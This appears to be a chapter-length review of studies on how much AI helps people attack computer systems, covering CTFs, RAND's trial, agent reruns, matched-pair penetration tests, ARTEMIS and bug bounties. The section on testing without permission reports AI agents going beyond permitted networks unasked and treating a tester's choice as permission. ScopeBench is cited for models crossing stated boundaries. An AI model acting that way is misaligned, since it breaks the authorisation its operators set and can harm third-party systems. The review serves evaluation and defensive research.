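In a CTF the organiser has already chosen the target, so players have less use for hunches about where to look. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a typical challenge gives the player an isolated target, a vulnerability that certainly exists and no active defenders. Players still choose which challenge to try first, but each challenge's category and points value hint at the kind of flaw and its difficulty. *CTFExplorer* (2026) adds that tests with a single target lack distractors, so agents meet fewer dead ends and may appear to reason better than they do.

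The flag also gives players an automatic way to check results. They can repeatedly ask an AI for the flag and be wrong many times without much harm, because the contest rejects every wrong answer. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives an example from professional testing, where a system returns data that look private. This is a flaw only if the owner did not mean the data to be public, and no flag can confirm that. A professional who sent a client twenty false positives for each real flaw would waste a lot of the client's time.

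Knowing that a flaw exists also changes when it makes sense to stop searching. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a component contains a serious flaw, and that a day's search would find it 80% of the time. After a day without success, the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 2%, and the tester should probably move on. A CTF player who fails for a day still knows the flaw is there, because the challenge's author planted it.

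A CTF therefore leaves players mostly with one of the three roles in a joint search, that of the innovator, who produces candidate solutions. Agents do this quickly and cheaply. People can still help by noticing that an agent is stuck, as the private agent's developers did, but contests give them little chance to show whether they can pick a promising target or recognise a hopeless one. An expert who adds nothing to an agent's CTF score could still add a lot in an open-ended penetration test.

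## RAND's randomised trial of AI help in cyberattacks and its rerun with agents

Players in a CTF contest choose whether to use AI, so a team that does well with AI might have done well without it. RAND, a US non-profit research institute, removed that choice in a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave half of its 157 participants access to AI tools and had the other half work without them. Most differences between the two groups were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which solved all of them with very little human help.

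### The participants and their tools

RAND didn't recruit expert offensive researchers because the trial was about less skilled attackers. The participants ranged from novices to "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours for challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a complete attack.

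People in the AI group used 2025 models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models probably differed in ability, and the trial's results combine them.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience. Unlike at NeuroGrid, chance alone determined who had AI, so a difference between the groups too large to be explained by chance would almost certainly be due to the AI.

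*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways that even a randomised trial can go wrong. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which makes uplift look smaller than it is. People in the AI group may hardly use the AI, in which case the trial correctly measures the effect of access but understates the effect of use.

### Completion rates and speed

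On the easiest attack chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. RAND says its estimates of how much AI helped participants complete the three chains are generally statistically insignificant, and that the evidence that novices gained more is "limited".

A rough calculation shows how uncertain an 18-point gain can be. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% of those without AI finished the chain. The margin of error on the gain would then be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight drop in the completion rate to a near tripling of it. The 13-point difference between the two tiers is even less certain. If the technical groups were the same size, its margin of error would be almost 30 points.

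RAND suggests that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most. Basque and colleagues saw something similar in reverse engineering.

However, the same help can produce different gains in percentage points depending on how likely people were to succeed without it. If AI multiplied everyone's odds of finishing by 2.5, someone with a 20% chance would rise to 38%, a gain of 18 points, and someone with a 91% chance would rise to 96%, a gain of 5. These match the gains RAND measured, even though AI helps both people equally in this example. Technical participants may have had less than a 91% chance of finishing the easiest chain without AI, but the gains of 18 and 5 points alone can't show that AI was more useful to novices.

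Participants who finished a challenge also did so faster with AI, by a factor of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants, but neither result was statistically significant. Because the comparison leaves out everyone who failed, random assignment no longer fully ensures that the two groups are alike. As at NeuroGrid, the AI group may include slow solvers who would have failed without AI, so the true gain in speed could be larger than measured.

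### Onboarding uplift

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. "Execution" uplift would instead have helped them at every stage of the attack.

If AI only helps people get started, it has little effect on how many finish a long chain of steps. If a novice has a 50% chance of passing each of five steps, the chance of passing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance to 80% on only the first step, the chance of finishing rises to 5%. If it raises the chance to 80% on every step, about a third of novices finish.

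The early gain may still matter outside a trial. Participants had eight hours, but a real attacker who gets past the discouraging first stage can spend weeks on the rest or try many targets. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and advises AI developers to avoid enabling people who would otherwise never have started.

The trial doesn't show whether skills or motivation mattered more. Giving a third group a good written introduction to the subject might have helped to separate the two, since the text would have provided the basic skills without a chatbot's continuing encouragement.

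The pattern could also arise simply because any help from AI is easiest to detect on the first questions in a chain, which more people reach and which may also be less difficult. Too few people reached the later questions to show whether the AI would have helped them there.

### When almost everyone fails

Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Researchers call this a floor effect. When almost everyone scores zero, the groups look alike even if one received substantial help.

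If AI multiplies the odds of success by 2.5, as in the earlier example, a person with a 1% chance of finishing would rise to about 2.5%. With 78 people in each group, RAND would have expected roughly one success without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need more than 1,200 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 2,100 per group.

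This hypothetical uplift is a ratio of 2.5 but a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. The ratio would be alarming if thousands of people were attempting the attack, but one or two successes in a trial are too few to estimate it.

A laboratory trial had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices attempting a set of tasks that model a complex virology procedure. About four people (5.2%) completed the tasks with a language model, and about five (6.6%) did with only the internet. The result makes a huge benefit unlikely but is compatible with moderate benefit or harm.

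The cause of low scores in both groups is also unclear, since the AI may have given bad advice or people may have been unable to use good advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) went back to the biology trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the obstacle was at least partly the AI rather than the novices' lack of practical skill.

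Scoring intermediate steps is one way to detect differences that a floor in the final scores would hide, and it's how RAND noticed the onboarding effect. RAND also recommends focusing future measurements on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little more help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one query, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says this made participants less efficient.

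The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. That is the right measure for deciding whether to release a model with those safeguards, but it probably understates the help available to an attacker whose model has none. Comparing participants who got refusals with those who didn't wouldn't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift, because RAND didn't assign refusals at random. The people who got them may have been asking for the most useful help. A trial could measure the reduction by randomly giving some participants a version of the same model without safeguards.

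### The same challenges with agents

Sperisen and colleagues reran the challenges using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They published the results on 25 June 2026, four weeks after the report on the human trial. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, including those that almost no one in the human trial had solved. Model usage fees for the whole set came to less than $20.

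The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in mostly when a process froze. The agent worked autonomously by ordinary standards, though someone had to notice the frozen processes and know how to get it going again.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent came across progress that a different model had made on the same target and used it, which saved time and money, so at least one result is somewhat too favourable. Sperisen and colleagues treat the episode as a finding in itself, since real attackers' agents might also exploit what an earlier intruder left behind.

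Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. But no novices took part in the rerun, and the people who ran it worked at the institute that had carried out the trial. A real novice might give the agent a vague goal, fail to notice that it had stopped, or give up during installation. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still daunt some people, but point out that a chatbot can help with it. Their conclusion is probably right for these challenges, because the agent needs so little from its user that a novice has few ways to spoil the result.

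The result is harder to extend to real targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. But they also note that nobody was defending the targets in these challenges, and that AI may be strengthening defenders too. They want future tests to include people or systems that can detect and respond to attacks. Even against undefended targets, the April 2026 agents are no longer a good guide to the limits of AI. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer models broke into a better-secured simulated network in every completed run.

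### Model, tools or prompts

The rerun differed from the trial in at least three ways. It used newer models. These models worked as agents that could run commands and react to the results, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots. Researchers also prompted the agents with whole challenges, while the trial's participants had decided for themselves what to ask.

| | Person using a chatbot | Agent working almost alone |
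|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested on these challenges |
| 2026 models | Not tested on these challenges | Solved everything |

Two of the four combinations of model and way of working were not tested, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The rerun does rule out the explanation that the agents succeeded because an expert told them what to do. Prompts may still matter, because simply delegating the whole task may have worked much better than asking a chatbot one question at a time.

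Other evidence suggests that agent tools were an important part of the change. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the security firms Irregular and Wiz tested three models with access to standard security tools in mid-to-late 2025. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also in RAND's trial. The agents solved nine of ten challenges based on real incidents. RAND's chains may have been harder, so this doesn't show that the 2025 models would have solved them. But the models may well have been capable of much more than chatbot users got out of them.

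Tools alone were not enough on the hardest problems. Anthropic entered Claude in the qualifying round for DEF CON's CTF in April 2025, and it solved none of the challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* credits the combination of newer models and better agent software for a jump in performance on private challenges that models had almost never solved before.

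AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* separates some of these influences. It compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated networks, and varied how much computing each could use. Performance rose steadily as the computing budget multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. The same model can therefore look weak or strong depending on how much its user spends on computing.

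Running the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges would be the cheapest way to fill a gap in the table, and might cost about as much as the rerun did. It would also add an AI-only condition from the same year as the trial's other two conditions, avoiding the mismatch between AI generations that weakened the reverse-engineering comparison.

### Why the results say little about experts

The gain from AI fell from 18 points for novices to 5 for technical participants, but both figures come from the easiest chain, where an expert would probably have succeeded without AI. They therefore don't show that experts would gain nothing on the harder chains. There, experts might have been the only people with a reasonable chance of success, and AI could have helped them more than anyone else. RAND's trial couldn't test this because almost all of its participants failed the harder chains.

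The rerun can't show how much AI help amplifies expert intuition either, because the agents solved every challenge. An expert and a complete beginner using them would have got the same score.

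## Penetration testing by matched pairs with and without AI

RAND's trial had no AI-only condition using the same models as its participants. *Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026 by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (not the Yu and colleagues who reviewed research on fuzzing), included one. In that study, 20 people with penetration-testing experience tested a network with an AI agent, 20 tested it without one, and the agent, using the same model, tested it once by itself.

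The testers didn't have a CTF's flags and ready-made targets, so they had to choose what to attack, decide when to give up on it, judge whether their evidence was good enough to report, and stay within the part of the network they were allowed to test.

### Forty testers on copies of one network

The researchers paired testers mainly by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use any language model. The assisted and unassisted groups each had 20 testers: three with extensive professional experience, ten with sustained experience of working independently, six with established hands-on experience and one who had only worked on some practical projects.

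Each tester had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network, which had an internet-facing outer zone and three internal zones behind it. Testers received only an entry address and a statement of which systems they were allowed to test.

The researchers checked every reported flaw against recordings and logs, and removed duplicates and unsupported claims. They scored each accepted finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 points (complete control of a machine).

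| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Obtained findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI scored higher and had more findings. Luck alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand studies.

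The highest score, 158, came from a tester without AI. That score raised the unassisted group's mean considerably, and without it the mean would have been about 20.

Flaws in the two most serious categories account for 78% of the gap in mean scores between assisted and unassisted testers. Assisted testers found an average of 9.4 such flaws, compared with 4.1 for unassisted testers.

The group with AI also had more findings rejected, though at a fairly similar rate. Yu and colleagues rejected a quarter of its 411 candidate findings, or about 105. The group without AI submitted 139, and the published totals imply that the reviewers rejected about 27 of them, or 19%. Some reports written with AI attributed a real result to the wrong machine, and one described a suspected weakness as a successful account takeover.

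### Flaws that only one group found

The assisted group found 104 distinct flaws and the unassisted group found 62, including 46 that both groups found. That leaves 58 that only the assisted group found and 16 that only the unassisted group found. Eleven of those 16 were in the two most serious categories.

Chance alone would produce some difference in findings, as it would between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, so the 16 are not necessarily flaws that only human intuition could reach. Several of them may come from the three unassisted testers who reached the internal zones, since hardly anyone else without AI got that far.

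There is better evidence that assisted and unassisted testers differed in the routes they took. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 first entered through the same application. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside used another route, which no assisted tester managed to use. Only one assisted tester had the AI try it, and when the attempt failed, the AI went back to looking elsewhere. So a company that hires several testers who all use the same model may get less variety than it expects.

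The 40 testers, 20 of whom used the same model as the AI working alone, together found 120 of the 128 catalogued flaws. The AI working alone found the other eight, probably because it spent a long time on one application in the outer zone, which testers tended to leave once they stopped finding flaws there.

### Getting inside

All 40 testers gained some access in the outer zone, so the groups with and without AI differed mainly in how many testers got past it. In both groups, testers who got past it had findings on about eight machines each, compared with fewer than two for those who didn't.

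AI may still have been useful once testers were inside. The three who got there unaided were probably among the best in their group. The 13 assisted testers must have included many of more ordinary ability, yet they covered almost as many machines.

The AI alone made 22 findings but never got into the internal network. One assisted tester had been stuck on the same application where the AI alone spent its time. The tester judged that it was time to stop and told the AI to return to a different application, through which it got into the internal network.

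Two other testers faced nearly the same decision when the AI reported that it had run out of promising options. One tester told it to keep going and search more widely, and it found another way in. The other accepted the AI's assessment and stopped.

Yu and colleagues picked these examples knowing how they had turned out. Some testers may also have steered the AI away from something that was about to work, and nobody would know.

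### What 1,131 interventions consisted of

The researchers found 1,131 points in the assisted testers' logs and recordings where a person intervened. Two experts labelled the purpose of each intervention and compared what the AI did before and after it. An intervention could have more than one purpose, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose of the intervention | Number | Share of all interventions | How often the AI then switched to a different path |
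|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: setting the next step or target | 544 | 48.1% | 38.6% |
| Constraining: limiting or stopping the work | 243 | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Giving information | 196 | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Approving a proposal | 193 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Asking for information or a check | 146 | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Correcting an error | 40 | 3.5% | 20.0% |

All 20 testers started by giving the AI the whole task, but the median tester still intervened 44 times, or about once every 11 minutes.

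Steering includes both expert hunches and much easier decisions, such as choosing an option from the AI's own list. About 60% of the steering instructions came when the AI had paused for a reply, sometimes after listing possible next steps. The roughly 217 unprompted instructions, or 11 per person over eight hours, are more likely to reflect a tester's own idea.

The AI stayed on the same path after 55.3% of steering instructions, and after another 6.1% it added a new line of work without dropping the old one. Telling the AI to look harder at its current target also counts as steering, so an unchanged path doesn't mean the AI ignored the instruction.

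The log can't show what the AI would have done if the tester had said nothing. The AI changed direction after 44.5% of interventions that steered or constrained it, compared with 16.1% of those that did neither. The gap suggests that the instructions did change its direction. The coding doesn't measure whether the new direction was better.

Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). This does not prove that intervening raises scores, because success may also lead to more interventions. A tester who gets inside the network has more machines to choose between and more decisions to make.

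Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether testers who intervene more score higher. Two testers each used roughly 500 million tokens. One intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But a third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, using about three times as many tokens.

Experience did seem to matter in one small episode, when a tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the AI to find out why. The AI found the problem, changed its approach and took full control of an internal machine. In another session, the AI corrected the tester, who had misread some information about the network.

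### Testing without permission

Penetration testing is legal because the owner agrees to it, and the agreement covers only certain systems. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScopeBench* that someone who finds a flaw on any other system has at best found nothing useful and at worst committed a crime.

Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 took at least one action outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The testers with AI took 505 such actions in total, and those without it took 8. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but excluding them and their matched partners still leaves 11 of 16 testers with AI who went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

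Part of the increase could come from the assisted testers getting further, since someone inside a network can see more systems they aren't supposed to touch. That can't explain all of it, because the AI working alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without getting inside.

In some sessions the AI went beyond the permitted networks without being asked. One tester told it to check two permitted parts of the network, but it found a third and began testing that too. In another session, the tester and the AI shared responsibility. The AI suggested a forbidden network as one of several options, the tester picked it, and the AI then treated the choice as permission, even after recognising that the original instructions didn't include that network.

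These sessions also show that human approval can be a weak safeguard when the person approving chooses quickly from a list. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope technically, for example by blocking connections to systems outside it.

Caldwell and colleagues reached a similar view after running eight models alone on 30 tasks. The models crossed a clearly stated boundary in 13% to 66% of their runs, depending on the model. These rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary work, because the researchers made every task impossible to complete without crossing the boundary. Writing the rules more formally made no consistent difference. More capable models weren't always worse. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no restrictions, but it stayed within bounds in 70% of its restricted runs, compared with 34% for Sonnet.

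Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Among those who usually give the AI a goal and let it plan the work, 43% named straying outside safe or permitted limits as one of their main problems, compared with 6% of those who use AI only for small, specific jobs. Of all respondents, 85% would keep people involved even if AI could do all the technical work, most often to control risk.

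A criminal has no permitted scope to respect, so for measuring uplift to attackers the out-of-scope actions are not a cost.

### One run of one cheap model

Yu and colleagues ran the AI alone only once, so the comparison between assisted testers and the AI alone is much weaker than the comparison between the two groups of people. They conclude that people and AI together get deeper into a network than the AI does by itself. But even if the AI alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the assisted testers, a single run would fail 35% of the time.

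Its score of 76 could equally be lucky or unlucky. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four older models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable machine. GPT-4o-mini broke into all three of the machine's services in 56 of its 100 runs, with nothing changed between runs.

More runs would have been cheap, since the assisted testers' use of the model cost only about $8 each, or about 5% of their pay. If two more solo runs had also failed to get inside, the claim about depth would have been fairly convincing, because a tester with a 65% success rate would fail three times in a row only about 4% of the time.

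The model was also inexpensive. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it in September as the smallest in a new family, and Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, it still scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of every rival with a listed score. But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is quite different from finding a way through an unfamiliar network. A stronger model might have got into the network without help, given that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, while its predecessor solved only 17%.

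### How expert were the testers?

The median tester without AI made two findings in eight hours, which seems low given that 13 of the 20 people in each group had sustained or extensive experience. The network may have been hard, or eight hours may have been too short.

Flat pay may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Everyone received about $150 whatever they found, and an agent keeps working when its user loses interest, whereas a bored tester without AI gets nothing done.

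The ban on language models may have had a similar effect. In the survey, 95% of respondents had used them for penetration testing in the past year, so some of the unassisted testers were probably working without a tool they normally rely on. They may have done worse than they would have before they began using it.

Yu and colleagues don't break down the results by experience, which is the biggest gap for the question of expert intuition. They had only three pairs at the highest experience level, too few to show whether AI helps the best testers as much as it helps the rest. The score of 158 suggests at least one person did very well without AI.

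### How much depends on the points

The comparison between the two groups of people hardly depends on the scoring scale. Testers with AI scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI, reported 2.7 times as many findings, and reported 2.3 times as many in the two most serious categories.

The scoring scale matters more for the AI alone. It made 44% more findings than the average assisted tester but scored only 15% higher, because its findings were less serious on average. A scale that gave more weight to serious flaws would shrink or reverse that lead. Getting inside the network adds to neither the count nor the score, except through the flaws a tester then finds there. People seem to have added nothing to the AI's score, but they seem to have helped a lot with getting deeper into the network.

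### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues used stronger human testers and a real network. They invited ten professionals to test a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Most of the ten had discovered serious flaws in widely used software. Each received $2,000 for at least ten hours' work.

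Lin and colleagues also built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on different targets in parallel. One version, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall with 95.2 points, between two professionals who scored 111.4 and 90. The other, which used only GPT-5, came seventh with 53.2, behind five of the ten professionals.

The score added points for severity to points for technical difficulty. The better version's second place doesn't depend much on combining them, since it would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings. But this was the better of two attempts, and it led third place by about as many points as one good finding earned.

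In an appendix, Lin and colleagues describe comparing the agent's work with that of one of the strongest professionals, then designing a second version of its software based on that comparison. They don't make clear whether the ranked runs used this version. If those runs did, some of the agent's success came from studying an expert's work on the same network.

The abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

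The software around the model made a large difference, as it had in the campus CTF. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in a research agent called CyAgent.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS could hardly use. The professionals gave up on an outdated machine because modern web browsers refused to open its login page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser and got in. One professional made a note to come back to a promising server and never did. ARTEMIS would have sent a sub-agent to look at it immediately.

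The professionals' reports were more reliable. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid, compared with 9 of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and 6 of 11 from the other.

No agent went out of scope, whereas the solo agent in the matched-pair study did so 73 times. Someone watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time. ARTEMIS also checked that each finding was in scope before submitting it, and gave its sub-agents instructions meant to keep them in scope. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that its defences would normally have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether the people or the agents could have avoided detection.

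Nobody in the study worked together with ARTEMIS, so it compares people with AI but can't measure uplift.

### What a hint was worth

Lin and colleagues tested something close to an expert hunch. They chose four flaws that people had found but the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had missed, and had the agent search for each one again with five levels of hint. The weakest hint named only the machine. Each run lasted up to two hours.

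ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once. It succeeded in 7 of 12 runs with the three stronger levels of hint and in 1 of 8 with the two weaker levels. The paper's text and one of its tables differ on one flaw, so the true figures may be 8 of 12 and 0 of 8. Even the first gap would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Lin and colleagues conclude that failing to recognise the flaws limited the agent, ARTEMIS, more than lacking the skill to exploit them. When it had little more than the name of the affected machine, it often found some minor problem there, reported it and moved on. A person who could say what sort of flaw to expect would have helped it more than one who could only pick the machine, even though picking one machine out of 8,000 already removes most of the search.

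All of these hints were correct, because they came from people who had already found the flaws. Real hunches are often wrong. Suppose a correct hunch gives the agent a 58% chance of finding the flaw, a wrong one guarantees that it fails, and the name of the machine alone gives it a 12.5% chance. Passing on a hunch then improves the agent's chances only if the hunch is right a little more than one time in five. The studies of experts at work didn't check how often their hunches were right, so we don't know whether they are right that often.

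## Bug-bounty programmes as evidence

To compare ARTEMIS with professionals, Lin and colleagues had to recruit ten people and get a university's permission to attack its network. Bug bounties let thousands of people, and increasingly AI systems, search live products with the consent of the owners, who judge the results. Bounty records therefore cover far more targets than any experiment. But nobody assigns hunters to work with or without AI, and few explain how they searched.

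### From report to payment

A hunter who finds a flaw reports it to the bounty programme that covers the product, often through a platform such as HackerOne. The programme's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem, deciding whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, rating its severity, and checking whether anyone has already reported it. The programme usually pays only for the first valid report of a flaw, and it pays more for severe flaws.

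Triage takes a lot of skilled work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes triage at curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Seven experienced maintainers were assessing three or four reports a week, and each report could take from hours to several days. Most of the reports didn't identify a security problem.

A bug-bounty record shows the target, when the report arrived and what the programme decided. It is good evidence that a flaw was real, because a company has little reason to pay for a false positive. It leaves out the failed searches, the hours spent and why the hunter looked there. Public vulnerability records can credit a tool as well as a person, but the credit doesn't show which of them had the idea.

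The idea may even have come from someone else's discovery. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, an "army" of researchers gives them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

### XBOW's climb up the leaderboard

In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW, built by a start-up of the same name, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* calls the system fully autonomous and says it needs no human input. This is fair for the middle of the process, but people were involved at the start and end.

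HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW's staff built software to choose among them. They used language models and some manual work to extract each programme's rules. One programme that didn't allow automated scanners removed XBOW. The software then scored sites on how promising they looked, using signals such as their technology and whether they had a login form, and grouped near-identical sites. Human testers use similar cues, so the scoring system probably contains a good deal of expert intuition, as Fuzzilli does.

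In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, similarly said that people select the target and may supply login details, and the system then works alone.

When the AI proposed a flaw, automated "validators" tested it. Some used a language model and others were ordinary programs. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt recommends ordinary programs because he doesn't trust language models to judge whether a vulnerability exists. XBOW's security team then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW's post doesn't give the number of findings the team held back.

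| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged (acknowledged but not fixed) | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

(These add up to 1,044, while XBOW gives the total as nearly 1,060.)

Programmes had accepted 433 of XBOW's reports, or 49% of those they had decided on. Most duplicates also describe real flaws, and counting them raises the figure to 72%. XBOW's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission can't be right, though many of the reports marked "informative" concerned kinds of flaw that a programme's rules excluded. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally accept reports without paying for them.

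PentesterLab (2026) describes a later bot that Joseph Thacker and JD spent five months building. Programmes had accepted or were still triaging 77 of its 126 findings, marked 35 as duplicates, and closed 14 (11%) as informative or not applicable, compared with 23% for XBOW. The bot's builders may have been better than XBOW's at judging what a programme would accept, but they also had an extra year of progress in AI.

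### Why speed and volume pay

If two hunters find the same flaw, the programme pays the first and marks the second's report as a duplicate, though the second may have had the same insight only a day later. This favours machines, which can search around the clock.

Leaderboards also reward volume, because points add up. Suppose an expert spends a month on one flaw worth $20,000, while an AI system finds sixty worth $500 each. The system earns $30,000, and the totals don't show that only the expert's flaw took an unusual idea to find. One idea can also produce many reports if the same mistake occurs on many sites.

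Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hunters who report many small flaws. Its impact score was around 17 out of 50. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said such systems find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm automatically. De Moor disagreed that XBOW's findings were shallow. By XBOW's figures, a third of those from the previous 90 days were high or critical in severity.

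The ranking also compared a company with individuals, which HackerOne has since separated on its leaderboards. XBOW's bounties hadn't covered its computing costs, so a person who lived on bounties could hardly have afforded to work that way in 2025. That August, XBOW (2025) announced that it would stop pursuing the leaderboard, and described its product as a way to free human testers for harder problems.

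Bounties reward insight when few other people would have found the flaw, because the hunter doesn't have to rush to report it first. If dozens of AI systems are about to report the same flaw, insight earns little unless the hunter is also fast.

### curl with and without a bounty

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, has published unusually detailed figures on AI-assisted reports. Many of the reports from 2025 were worthless. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) show one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. In January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. According to ITPro, some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February.

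The reports then improved. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI reports became common. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg wrote that month in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI and that worthless ones were practically gone.

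Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from sending junk, but better models arrived at about the same time. Contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, so better models probably explain most of the improvement.

Reports kept coming after the payments stopped, so money can't have been the only motive. Finding a vulnerability in curl is also good publicity. Two of the batches below came from AISLE and Anthropic, which both sell AI. A third came from someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, after Stenberg accepted an offer of a scan.

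| Batch of reports, all in 2026 | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports within sixteen hours, January | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The last batch came from a service that scans important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts 36 of the 45 findings as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. Another had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 reports described something real, but the AI usually overrated its importance.

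The confirmation rates aren't fully comparable, because curl has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Maintainers now more often reject flaws that appear only when someone combines options in a way no real user would. The AI could have found the same flaw in March and in November and had it confirmed as a vulnerability only in March.

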